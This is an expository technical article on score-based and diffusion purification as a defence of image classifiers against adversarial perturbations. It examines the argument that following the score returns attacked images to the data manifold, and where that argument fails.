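# Score-based purification as an adversarial defence: the argument that it restores images to the data manifold, and where it fails

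## Adversarial examples, purification and the score function

Score-based purification is a defence for image classifiers in which a generative model processes each input before classification, to undo any change an attacker has made. The model is trained only to capture what natural images look like. It supplies the *score*, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density of images and points in the direction in which that density rises fastest. The usual argument for the method is that an attack pushes an image off the *data manifold*, the thin region of pixel space near which natural images lie, and that following the score moves the image back.

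Such attacks produce *adversarial examples*. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an altered image $x'$ that is close to the original $x$ under some distance measure and that the classifier labels incorrectly. The two images look the same to a person.

### Budgets, attackers and attacks

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ sets how close an adversarial example must stay to the original image. The $\ell_\infty$ norm caps the change to any single colour value, while the $\ell_2$ norm caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. Most published results use one of a few settings, which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adopts from the public leaderboard RobustBench. These are $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 or $\ell_2$ 0.5 on CIFAR-10 (60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes), and $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 on ImageNet,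 a collection of larger photographs. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by about 3% of the range. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by that much gives a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget, so the $\ell_2$ test is milder.

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a system still classifies correctly under a stated attack, budget and evaluation rule. It is an upper bound. For a given defence, better attacks can only lower it, which is why so many figures in this field are soon revised down.

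The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In the white-box setting of Athalye and colleagues, the attacker knows the classifier, its weights, the defence and the distribution of any random choices the defence makes, but not the draws themselves. A much weaker attacker has the classifier but no knowledge of the purifier. *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) calls this a preprocessor-blind attack and ranks it as the weakest on its list. An *adaptive* attack is designed after the defence is fully specified, with full knowledge of the defence.

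Four attack tools recur. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the classifier's loss $L$ and then projects back into the budget:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x_k), y)\big).$$

AutoAttack, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced, runs two self-tuning versions of PGD and two further attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) deals with a preprocessor $P$ whose gradient is missing or useless. The attacker runs $P$ as normal on the way forward, but on the way back replaces its derivative with that of a simpler function. Since a purifier returns something close to its input, the identity usually serves, and the gradient becomes

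$$\nabla_x f(P(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=P(x)}.$$

Expectation over transformation (EOT) lets an attacker handle a defence's randomness by averaging the gradient over many random runs of the defence, so that the step works against a typical run and not just one particular run.

### Adversarial training and purification

The standard defence changes the classifier itself. Adversarial training generates attacked images during training and fits the weights $\phi$ to them, as an approximation to the worst-case problem

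$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\phi(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Adversarial training uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum, which nobody can solve exactly. Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and evaluates $f(P(x))$. Training the purifier typically requires no labels, classifier or examples of attacks, so one purifier can, in principle, protect any existing classifier against unforeseen perturbations. This is the main argument for purification in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo et al., 2022), since most adversarially trained networks resist only the kind of attack they were trained on.

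Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. The 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel lists for the $\ell_\infty$ budget average 87.49% accuracy on clean images, twelve points below the best ordinary classifier, and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust of them reaches 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images.

Yoon and colleagues expected purification to lose less clean accuracy, because the purifier trains independently of the classifier. Early results do not support this very well. PixelDefend, the first system discussed below, lowered an ordinary network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 92% to 85%. An energy-based purifier by Hill and colleagues reached 84.12%, compared with 95.80% for the same architecture without a defence. Purification also slows every prediction, sometimes by adding hundreds or thousands of network evaluations.

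The more awkward difference is that purifiers are harder to test. An adversarially trained network is usually one differentiable function, so PGD can attack it directly, whereas a purifier is often a long loop with random draws inside. Athalye and colleagues used the term *obfuscated gradients* for the problems such designs cause. The gradients may be missing or wrong, vary with the random draw, or vanish or explode over many iterations. In each case the attack's search fails, though adversarial examples may still exist well within the perturbation budget. Of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, they found that seven relied on this effect, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. For the same reason, *RobustBench* (2020) restricts the kinds of model that its leaderboard accepts. Testing purifiers therefore required custom-built attacks, and the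 first purifiers did badly against them.

### Purifiers before score models

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) introduced the term "purification" and the premise behind it in *PixelDefend*. They hypothesised that adversarial examples fool classifiers because they lie in low-probability regions of the training distribution, where the classifier has not been trained. To test this, they trained a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each colour value from the values before it and so gives an explicit likelihood for a whole image. Attacked images had systematically lower likelihoods than clean ones, although the PixelCNN had not been trained on any attacked images.

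The defence followed from the finding. PixelDefend looks for the most probable image within a small box around the input,

$$\max_{x^*} p(x^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x^* - x'\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}},$$

and approximates the answer with one greedy pass over the pixels. The box does a specific job. A change that small is barely visible, so the true label should stay the same; with too large a box, every input would drift towards the single most probable image. On CIFAR-10 the box allowed 16 colour steps. Against attacks of 8 steps an ordinary ResNet went from 0% accuracy without the defence to 46% with it.

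Song and colleagues gave three reasons to think that an attack on the whole PixelDefend pipeline would be hard. First, gradients vanished when they unrolled the purification into one deep network. Second, the likelihood surface was too rugged for gradient methods. Third, the generative model and the classifier were trained separately, so the direction that raises an image's probability should have little to do with the direction that causes an error. Their own end-to-end attack took about ten hours on 100 images and did not fool the classifier on any of them. But the first two reasons describe the difficulty of computing a gradient. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, which does not need that gradient, and cut accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust.

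Defense-GAN uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator $G$ turns a random code $z$ into an image, and replaces each input with the nearest image that $G$ can produce. Working on handwritten digits, Athalye and colleagues searched the generator's outputs and found images $G(z)$ that were close to a real digit but that the classifier got wrong. If Defense-GAN always found the nearest image, it would return these images unchanged, and its accuracy against this attack would be 0%. In practice it searches by gradient descent, which is imperfect, and a BPDA attack succeeded only 45% of the time. The remaining accuracy therefore came partly from errors in the projection, although the defence was designed to rely on accurate projection.

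Energy-based models came next. They write the density as $p(x) \propto e^{-E(x)}$ for a learned energy $E$, and they purify by running a Langevin chain from the attacked image:

$$x_{k} = x_{k-1} - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\nabla_x E(x_{k-1}) + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\varepsilon_k, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Each step of the chain moves the image towards higher density and adds a little noise, so the chain gradually loses information about its starting point, including the perturbation. A chain that ran long enough would lose the image as well, so the method depends on stopping after the perturbation has gone but while the object remains. Yoon and colleagues put the usual length at more than 1,000 steps. In their tests, the version by Hill and colleagues kept 78.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when the attacker ignored the purifier, and 54.90% under BPDA with EOT. Although this was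 a large fall, enough accuracy remained to make following the density seem worth trying again with a better generative model.

### The score and how a network learns it

A Langevin chain follows the direction $-\nabla_x E(x)$, which equals the score, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$. The density $p(x) = e^{-E(x)}/Z$ contains a normalising constant $Z$ that cannot be computed for images, but $Z$ does not depend on $x$, so it drops out of the gradient. A network can therefore learn the score directly, without learning the energy.

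One obstacle is that clean images may have no usable score. If they lie exactly on a thin surface, the density is zero everywhere else and its logarithm is undefined, which is precisely where a purifier would need it. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the standard remedy, which is to add Gaussian noise. Let $\tilde{x} = x + \sigma\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$. The noised images have the density

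$$p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) = \int \mathcal{N}(\tilde{x};\, x, \sigma^2 I)\,p(x)\,dx,$$

which is positive everywhere and has a score at every point. From here on, "score" means $\nabla \log p_\sigma$ at a stated noise level.

*Denoising score matching* learns it from examples. Take a clean image, add known noise, and train a network $s_\theta$ to predict the direction back to the clean image, scaled by the variance:

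$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\tilde{x}}\left\| s_\theta(\tilde{x};\sigma) - \frac{x-\tilde{x}}{\sigma^2}\right\|^2 .$$

For any one pair the target points at one particular image. But many clean images could have produced the same $\tilde{x}$, and a network that minimises squared error learns the average of its targets. That average turns out to be the score. To see why, differentiate $p_\sigma$ under the integral. The gradient of the Gaussian with respect to $\tilde{x}$ is the Gaussian times $(x-\tilde{x})/\sigma^2$, so dividing by $p_\sigma(\tilde{x})$ gives

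$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{x-\tilde{x}}{\sigma^2}\,\Big|\,\tilde{x}\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x\mid\tilde{x}]-\tilde{x}}{\sigma^2}.$$

Rearranging yields Tweedie's formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[x\mid\tilde{x}] = \tilde{x} + \sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(\tilde{x}).$$

The best estimate of the clean image, in the sense of least mean squared error, is the noisy image plus the noise variance times the score. (The name comes from the statistician Herbert Robbins, who credited M. C. K. Tweedie; according to *A New Perspective On Denoising Based On Optimal Transport* (2023), an earlier source credits the astronomer Arthur Eddington.)

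The formula's estimate is an average over candidate clean values, so when the noise leaves several candidates plausible, the estimate can fall between them. Suppose the clean data take only two values, $+1$ and $-1$, equally often. Then $\mathbb{E}[x\mid\tilde{x}] = \tanh(\tilde{x}/\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, an observation at 0.6 gives an estimate of 0.98, almost exactly a real data point. With $\sigma = 1$, the same observation gives 0.54, a value that no clean data point takes. In images, this averaging appears as blur. Lai and colleagues write that at high noise the score mostly pulls towards the overall mean.

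The formula also assumes the true score, but a defence has only a network's estimate of it. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) shows that an error $e$ in the score becomes an error $\sigma^2 e$ in the denoised estimate. These errors are unlikely to be uniform. Lai and colleagues note that score estimates are least reliable where the density is low, because training samples there are scarce. If Song and colleagues are right that adversarial examples lie in these regions, a purifier has to start where its score is least reliable. Training at larger noise levels fills in the sparse regions but gives a coarser score. The score can also vanish, which leaves the purifier with no direction to follow. *PurSAMERE* (2026) points out that this can happen at a saddle point of the density, and that the learned score can also have false zeros.

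### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns the score at a whole range of noise levels and joins them into a process that runs from data to noise and back. In the variance-preserving form, which Nie and colleagues use, the forward process is the stochastic differential equation

$$dx = -\tfrac12\beta(t)\,x\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,dw, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

where $w$ is Brownian motion and $\beta(t)$ sets how fast noise enters. The first term shrinks the image and the second adds noise, so that by $t=1$ almost nothing but Gaussian noise remains. Nobody has to simulate this step by step, since the result has a closed form:

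$$x(t) = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x(0) + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}.$$

Writing $p_t$ for the density of images at time $t$, a theorem of Anderson from 1982 gives the process that runs the other way:

$$dx = \big[-\tfrac12\beta(t)\,x - \beta(t)\,\nabla\log p_t(x)\big]dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w}.$$

Time now runs backwards, so $dt$ is negative and the score term pushes towards higher density. $\bar{w}$, a Brownian motion in reversed time, still adds fresh noise. The score is the only unknown in the equation, so replacing it with $s_\theta$ gives a working generator.

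There is a deterministic variant, the *probability-flow* equation:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[x + \nabla\log p_t(x)\big].$$

The probability flow ODE has half the score term of the reverse-time SDE and no noise. With the exact score, it carries $p_t$ back to the same distribution of clean images as the SDE does. Its starting point determines its output, which makes it useful for separating the effect of the score from the effect of randomness.

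Purifiers use these tools in different ways. Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), from Yoon and colleagues, adds noise once and then follows the learned score in short deterministic steps. DiffPure, from Nie and colleagues, runs the forward process to an intermediate noise level $t^*$ and then runs the reverse process from there. The theory above does not fully justify either method. The reverse equations guarantee only that if the starting points follow $p_t$, the results follow the data distribution. They do not guarantee that an image of a cat will still show the same cat, or any cat, after purification. An attacked image with added noise also does not follow $p_t$ exactly, because the attacker chose the perturbation.

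### The manifold-restoring argument

According to *NAPPure* (2025), typical purification methods share the idea that perturbed images are bad samples that deviate from the data manifold, and that a generative model drives them back to it. This argument has five premises.

1. Natural images lie near a low-dimensional manifold in pixel space.
2. Adversarial perturbations move an image off that manifold.
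3. At the perturbed image, the score points back towards the manifold.
4. The point to which the image returns has the original label.
5. The attacker cannot steer the return.

The evidence from *PixelDefend* supports a weaker claim than the second premise. Low likelihood under a PixelCNN is not the same as distance from a manifold, and it does not by itself explain the classifier's mistakes. Song and colleagues found that random noise of 8 colour steps also pushed images out of the training distribution, but it lowered their ordinary ResNet's accuracy only from 92% to 87%, whereas an iterative attack of the same size lowered it to 0%. Low likelihood is therefore not enough to make an image adversarial, and it does not seem to be necessary either, since Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits among Defense-GAN's own outputs.

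Tweedie's formula is the natural support for the third premise, but it holds for Gaussian noise of known variance, and an adversarial perturbation is neither Gaussian nor random. Adding Gaussian noise first brings the input closer to those conditions, though it also widens the set of clean images that the formula averages over.

If $+1$ and $-1$ are different classes in the two-point example with $\sigma = 0.5$, the score pulls an observation at $-0.1$ towards $-1$, even though such observations come from $+1$ nearly one time in three. The score measures density and carries no information about which class an image started in. PixelDefend protected the label with a hard limit on how far an image could move. The reverse diffusion process has no such limit, so protecting the label depends on the choice of noise level.

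The fifth premise is logically redundant, because if every perturbation within the budget left the manifold and every return preserved the label, an attacker could not steer the purifier to a wrong label. It is still needed because the support for the other premises comes from typical perturbations, mostly computed against the classifier alone, and an attacker who knows the purifier can search for exceptions.

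## Theory: when the score points back to the data manifold

The third premise, that the score at a perturbed image points back towards the manifold, has the firmest mathematical support. It is a theorem for data on a smooth surface blurred by a little Gaussian noise. A short calculation shows why it holds and under what conditions.

### Denoising as projection

Suppose that clean images lie exactly on a smooth surface $\mathcal{M}$ of dimension $k$, inside a space of $D$ colour values, and that $p$ is their density along the surface. The noised density from the previous section then becomes

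$$p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) \propto \int_{\mathcal{M}} e^{-\|\tilde{x}-x\|^2/2\sigma^2}\,p(x)\,dx.$$

Each clean image $x$ contributes a weight that drops steeply with its squared distance from $\tilde{x}$. Let $\pi(\tilde{x})$ be the point of the surface nearest to $\tilde{x}$. When $\sigma$ is small, almost all the weight comes from clean images very close to $\pi(\tilde{x})$. Over so small a patch the surface is nearly flat and $p$ hardly changes, so the integral is roughly the weight at $\pi(\tilde{x})$ times factors for the local density and curvature. Its logarithm is

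$$\log p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) \approx -\frac{\|\tilde{x}-\pi(\tilde{x})\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log p(\pi(\tilde{x})) + c(\tilde{x}) + \text{const},$$

where $c$ depends on the curvature but not on $\sigma$. The gradient of half the squared distance to a surface is the displacement from the nearest point, so

$$\nabla\log p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) \approx -\frac{\tilde{x}-\pi(\tilde{x})}{\sigma^2} + b(\tilde{x}),$$

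with $b$ collecting the gradients of the density and curvature terms. The first term is perpendicular to the surface and points straight at it. Halving $\sigma$ makes it four times as strong, while $b$ stays the same size.

Putting this into Tweedie's formula cancels the displacement:

$$\mathbb{E}[x\mid\tilde{x}] = \tilde{x}+\sigma^2\nabla\log p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) \approx \pi(\tilde{x}) + \sigma^2 b(\tilde{x}).$$

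One denoising step therefore lands near the closest point on the manifold, with an error of order $\sigma^2$. *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for the variance-preserving process, assuming that the density along the manifold is smooth and never falls to zero. For data spread evenly over the manifold, *Curvature-Driven Manifold Fitting Under Unbounded Isotropic Noise* (Li and Yao, 2026) shows that the estimate misses the manifold by about $\tfrac{k}{2}\sigma^2$ times the mean curvature. The estimate falls on the concave side because the average of points on a curved patch lies inside the curve.

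### A worked example on a circle

Take data spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, with $\sigma = 0.1$. Put the noisy point on the horizontal axis at radius $r$. A clean point at angle $\theta$ is at squared distance $r^2 + 1 - 2r\cos\theta$, so its weight is proportional to $e^{(r/\sigma^2)\cos\theta}$. The vertical parts of the average cancel, which leaves an estimate on the axis at radius

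$$\frac{\int \cos\theta\; e^{\kappa\cos\theta}\,d\theta}{\int e^{\kappa\cos\theta}\,d\theta} = \frac{I_1(\kappa)}{I_0(\kappa)}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{r}{\sigma^2},$$

where $I_0$ and $I_1$ are modified Bessel functions. At radius 1.2, $\kappa$ is 120 and the ratio is 0.9958. Li and Yao's curvature term gives $1-\sigma^2/(2r)$, which agrees to four decimal places. A displacement of 0.2 has shrunk to 0.004 in one step.

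Moving a clean point 0.2 radians along the circle instead displaces it by almost the same straight-line distance, 0.1997. The data look the same in both directions along the circle, so the score has no component along it, and denoising leaves the angle unchanged however many steps it takes. If a class boundary lies 0.1 radians along that path, the point has crossed it, and denoising does not correct the error.

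When data are spread unevenly around the circle, the score pulls points along it towards the densest region, wherever they started. With a density proportional to $e^{\cos\theta}$, angle 0 is about seven times as dense as the opposite side, and a point at 0.2 radians moves 0.002 radians towards angle 0 per step, whether it was displaced to 0.2 or belonged there all along. *NAPPure* describes the usual purification update as an ascent in probability density. At a fixed noise level, several hundred such steps on this circle would gather almost all the data near angle 0.

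### Reach and noise

The calculation requires a single nearest point on the manifold. The *reach* of a manifold is the largest distance $\tau$ such that every point closer than $\tau$ to the manifold has exactly one nearest point on it. For a circle, the reach is the radius. At the centre, every point of the circle is equally near, the score is zero, and the denoised estimate is the centre itself.

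The reach is small if the manifold bends tightly anywhere or if two parts of it pass close to each other. If the images of two classes lie on parallel sheets 0.2 apart, the reach is at most 0.1. A perturbation of length 0.1 can then move an image to the midpoint between the sheets, where distance doesn't indicate which class it came from.

Huang and colleagues state their expansion for points within half the reach, and for noise below a threshold that depends on the manifold. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* that Gaussian noise in $D$ dimensions has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{D}$, which must stay below the reach if noisy points are to remain where the nearest point on the manifold is unique. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a length of about 5.5, against at most 1.74 for a perturbation within the 8/255 limit. The theorem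 therefore covers noise strong enough to swamp the attack only if the manifold bends gently and its parts lie far apart, and nobody knows the reach of the manifold of natural images.

The curvature error also grows with the dimension $k$. On a unit sphere of dimension 100 with $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula predicts an error of 0.5, half the radius, which is too large for the expansion to be a useful approximation.

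Zhang and colleagues show that, with more noise, the score becomes a weighted sum of pulls towards many patches of the manifold rather than a pull towards the single nearest point. Each patch's weight is the probability that the noisy image came from it. On the circle with $\sigma = 1$, denoising moves a point from radius 1.2 to radius 0.51, far from any clean data.

### From a limiting direction to learned scores

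The earliest of these results concerns only the score's direction. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) proved that as the noise vanishes, the angle between the score and the direction to the nearest manifold point goes to zero, so the part of the score along the manifold becomes negligible next to the perpendicular part.

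They used this to measure the dimension of data. The method makes many slightly noisy copies of one data point and collects the score vector that a trained network returns for each. These vectors span the directions perpendicular to the manifold, and the number of remaining directions is the estimate of its dimension. For spheres of dimension 10 and 50 in a 100-dimensional space, the estimates were 11 and 51. For a curve that winds through all 100 dimensions, the method correctly gave 1, whereas a standard linear method gave 98. So trained networks can learn the geometry that the theorem describes, at least on synthetic data with Gaussian noise.

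The derivative of the score provides similar evidence. By the expansion above, a small move perpendicular to the manifold changes the score by an amount of order $1/\sigma^2$, while a move along the manifold changes it far less. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) reports that this contrast is clear enough in trained models to project off-manifold perturbations back onto the manifold. Those perturbations came from guidance, an extra term that steers image generation, not from an attacker.

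The limiting direction of the score does not give the size of the error at the noise level a defender uses. In 2026, Huang and colleagues bounded the error that remains after the leading term, Li and Yao identified the part due to curvature, and Zhang and colleagues showed how curvature mixes movement towards the manifold with movement along it. On a flat subspace there is no mixing, because one part of the score acts only perpendicular to the subspace and another only along it, and a single exact denoising step lands on the subspace at any noise level.

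Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, analyse how accurate a learned score has to be. When the log-density is expanded for small noise $\sigma$, the distance to the manifold appears at order $1/\sigma^2$ and the density along it only at order 1. Generated samples still concentrate on the manifold if the largest error in the score of their distribution grows more slowly than $1/\sigma^2$ as $\sigma$ shrinks. Recovering the correct distribution along the manifold requires that error to go to zero. With an error of constant size, the samples can follow any smooth distribution on the manifold.

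In the circle example, the true score at radius 1.2 has length 20.4, of which 20 comes from the distance to the circle. A network error of length 2 shifts the denoised point by 0.02, so the point still ends up close to the circle. But in the uneven example, the density contributes a pull of at most 1 along the circle, and an error of 2 in that direction would outweigh it. Li and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a network on data from an ellipse. At $\sigma = 0.01$, an ordinary Langevin sampler produced a distribution clearly different from the true one.

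This is mostly good for a generator, since its images can be realistic even if it produces them at the wrong frequencies. It is riskier for a purifier, because position along the manifold determines the class. A learned score can reliably make an image look natural without reliably preserving its class.

These theorems also assume more accuracy than training provides. Li and colleagues need a bound on the error at every point of a region, which they list as a limitation because training minimises an average. The average error over noised clean images can be low even when the error is large at rare inputs, and an attacker can search for those inputs.

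Even without such a search, an attacked image can be unlike the network's training inputs. If no noise is added, it is much closer to its clean original than training inputs at $\sigma = 0.1$ are to theirs.

### What projection does to a perturbation

A perturbation $\delta$ of a clean image $x$ has an off-manifold component, perpendicular to the manifold at $x$, and an on-manifold component, tangent to it. The manifold-restoring argument is strongest when the on-manifold component is zero and $\delta$ is shorter than the reach. The nearest manifold point to $x+\delta$ is then $x$ itself, so projection recovers the original image and its label.

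Projection does not remove the on-manifold component of a perturbation, and curvature can enlarge it. Li and Yao's formula for the derivative of the projection implies that, when projecting onto the unit circle, a small sideways move at radius $r$ becomes a move $1/r$ times as long along the circle. If a point is pushed inward to radius 0.5 and then 0.1 sideways, projection returns it to the circle about 0.2 radians from where it began. The magnification grows without limit as the point approaches the centre. An off-manifold push can therefore do damage even though projection removes it, because it can magnify a small on-manifold component.

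The theorems assume the first premise, that images lie on a manifold, and support the third for an exact score at low noise. They guarantee the original label only when the perturbation has no on-manifold component. Adding a lot of noise does not remove this limitation, because, as *NADD* (2026) notes, the convergence theorem behind DiffPure does not guarantee that a purified image keeps its class. How much protection projection offers therefore depends on the second premise, a claim about attacks and classifiers that no theorem about the score can settle.

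### Do adversarial perturbations leave the manifold?

The clearest evidence comes from artificial images, whose manifold is known because researchers built it. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) generated letters by rotating, scaling and shearing characters from 1,000 fonts. They attacked a classifier in the usual way, then searched for the nearest point on the manifold to each adversarial example. That point was almost always the original image, so the perturbations were close to perpendicular to the manifold. The search held the font and letter fixed at their true values, so it showed that the attacks left the manifold of the correct letter but did not test whether a purifier without the label would return to that letter.

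Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples that stay on the manifold, although these were much harder to find. They define such an example as an image that the classifier gets wrong even though its original label is still the most probable one. They regard these as ordinary generalisation errors, like those a classifier makes on unattacked test images. We cannot expect purification to repair them, because it is meant to move images onto the manifold and these are already there.

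*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) extends this to a task in which a network decides whether a drawn curve crosses itself. A program generates each curve from a short list of hidden parameters and computes its true label. A network trained on 66 million images reached 98.75% accuracy. A barely visible attack on the pixels cut that to 12.86%. An attack on the hidden parameters, which keeps the image on the manifold, cut it only to 94.8% at the worst of nine attack sizes. The remaining errors tended to lie near the true class boundary, where people also find the curves hard to judge.

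The amount of training data may matter a good deal here. A classifier trained on about 33,000 images instead of 66 million was 89.35% accurate on clean curves. CIFAR-10 is not much larger, so a classifier trained on it is likely to make more mistakes on the manifold that an attacker could find.

A plausible reason why ordinary attacks go off the manifold is that training data do not vary in the directions perpendicular to it, so nothing in training forces the classifier to behave sensibly in those directions. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, prove a result of this kind for two-layer ReLU networks. A larger gap between the dimension of the input space and that of the data leaves clean accuracy unchanged but makes the network more vulnerable to off-manifold perturbations.

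For photographs the manifold is unknown, so the answer depends on how it is approximated. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) approximates it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it. Small changes to the code give the on-manifold directions. The on-manifold component of an attack accounted for only 8% of its effect on the classifier's output on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet.

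This is largely expected, because almost any vector in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface. The same experiments measured the ratio of each attack's length to the length of its on-manifold component. For CIFAR-10 the ratio was 5.59, against 4.89 for a random vector, so the attacks pointed off the approximate manifold only slightly more than random noise does. The ratio was 3.68 against 7 for MNIST and 5.5 against 6.48 for ImageNet, so on those two datasets the attacks lay more along the approximate manifold than random noise does.

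A better test restricts attacks to one set of directions. Attacks restricted to off-manifold directions had to move an image almost exactly as far as unrestricted ones, while those restricted to on-manifold directions had to move it 3.6 times as far on MNIST, 6.2 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times on ImageNet. The test is weak because the autoencoder that supplied the directions was inaccurate. Its CIFAR-10 reconstructions were on average 7.88 away from the originals, while the unrestricted attacks had a length of about 0.3. The directions therefore belong to a surface much further from the image than any of the adversarial examples.

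Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, argue the opposite. They searched a generative model's inputs for ones that produce images that fool a classifier. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 50.18% accuracy under ordinary PGD but only 8.51% under this search. The budgets are not comparable, though, because the search limits the change to the generator's input, so the resulting image can be far from the original in pixels. Against ordinary classifiers, the search did slightly more damage than PGD on CIFAR-10 (3.41% accuracy left, against 5.39%), about the same on ImageNet, and less on MNIST.

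Their second experiment does equalise the budget. It treats the 500 directions in which the training images of a class vary most as on-manifold, and the 500 in which they vary least as off-manifold. Attacks of equal length did more damage in the on-manifold directions, where they left an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 12% accuracy, than in the off-manifold ones, where they left it with 22%.

However, directions of high variation describe a curved surface only crudely. Data on a circle vary equally in both directions of the plane, so this definition would count the push from radius 1 to 1.2 as on-manifold, although the score removes it almost entirely. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) also separates on-manifold from off-manifold dimensions by how much features vary, and links vulnerability to poor class separation on the manifold.

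The evidence supports a weaker version of the second premise. Attacks on an undefended classifier mostly work through off-manifold directions because those require the smallest perturbations, but on-manifold attacks also exist. A purifier that projected perfectly would force the attacker to use the larger on-manifold perturbations, and the autoencoder experiments allow a rough estimate of their size. On CIFAR-10 the average on-manifold attack had a length of 1.87, well above the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and just above the maximum of 1.74 that the 8/255 budget permits. On ImageNet the average was only 0.85. A budget of 4/255 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels permits lengths of up to 6.1, so an on-manifold attack could fit within it as long as no single colour value changed by more than 4/255.

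## The local Gaussian assumption

The projection theorems establish which way the score points, but not how far to follow it or when to stop. A working purifier has to determine both for every image without knowing how much of the input is perturbation. Yoon and colleagues did this in their purifier, ADP, by assuming that near any point the noised data density is approximately a single Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. This assumption gives a simple formula for the step length. It also implies that following the score always brings nearby points closer together, which is false in some of the regions an attacker would most want to reach.

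### How ADP works

The score network behind ADP learned from CIFAR-10 images at 232 noise levels, with standard deviations from 50 down to 0.0085. To classify an image, ADP goes through three steps:

1. It adds Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ to the input.
2. It follows the network's output $s$ in deterministic steps, $x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha_{t-1}\,s(x_{t-1})$, until the output is close to zero or the steps run out.
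3. It repeats this ten times with fresh noise, averages the class probabilities that the classifier gives for the ten results, and picks the most probable class.

Yoon and colleagues had no proof that the deterministic steps converge, but these steps raised accuracy much faster than the noisy steps of a Langevin chain. They argued that the initial noise should "screen out" the attack because it is larger than the perturbation, and that it makes the input look more like the noisy images on which the network trained. They set the noise level to 0.25 using a rule of thumb, which divides the median distance between two images by the square root of the number of colour values.

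### Deriving the step size

The length of the score grows roughly in proportion to $1/\sigma$ as the noise level $\sigma$ falls, which makes it awkward for one network to learn the score at every level. Yoon and colleagues therefore used a standard parameterisation in which the network never receives the noise level. It outputs $s(x)$, and the score at level $\sigma$ is $s(x)/\sigma$.

This is where the Gaussian assumption enters. Suppose that near $x_t$ the density is that of $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma_t^2 I)$, for some unknown centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma_t$. The score of that Gaussian is $-(x-\mu)/\sigma_t^2$. Multiplying by $\sigma_t$ gives the network's output:

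$$s(x) \approx -\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma_t}.$$

The formula for ADP therefore divides by $\sigma_t$ and not by its square.

A step of size $\alpha$ moves the point to $x_t + \alpha s(x_t)$, where the output is

$$s(x_{t+1}) \approx -\frac{x_t + \alpha s(x_t) - \mu}{\sigma_t} = \Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{\sigma_t}\Big)s(x_t).$$

Yoon and colleagues wanted each step to shrink the output by a fixed fraction $\lambda$, which requires $\alpha = \lambda\sigma_t$. To find $\sigma_t$, ADP takes a tiny trial step of size $\delta$ to $x' = x_t + \delta s(x_t)$ and checks how much the output has changed. By the same calculation $s(x') \approx (1-\delta/\sigma_t)\,s(x_t)$. Taking the inner product with $s(x_t)$ and solving for $\sigma_t$ gives

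$$\alpha_t = \lambda\sigma_t = \lambda\delta\left(1-\frac{s(x_t)^\top s(x')}{\|s(x_t)\|^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

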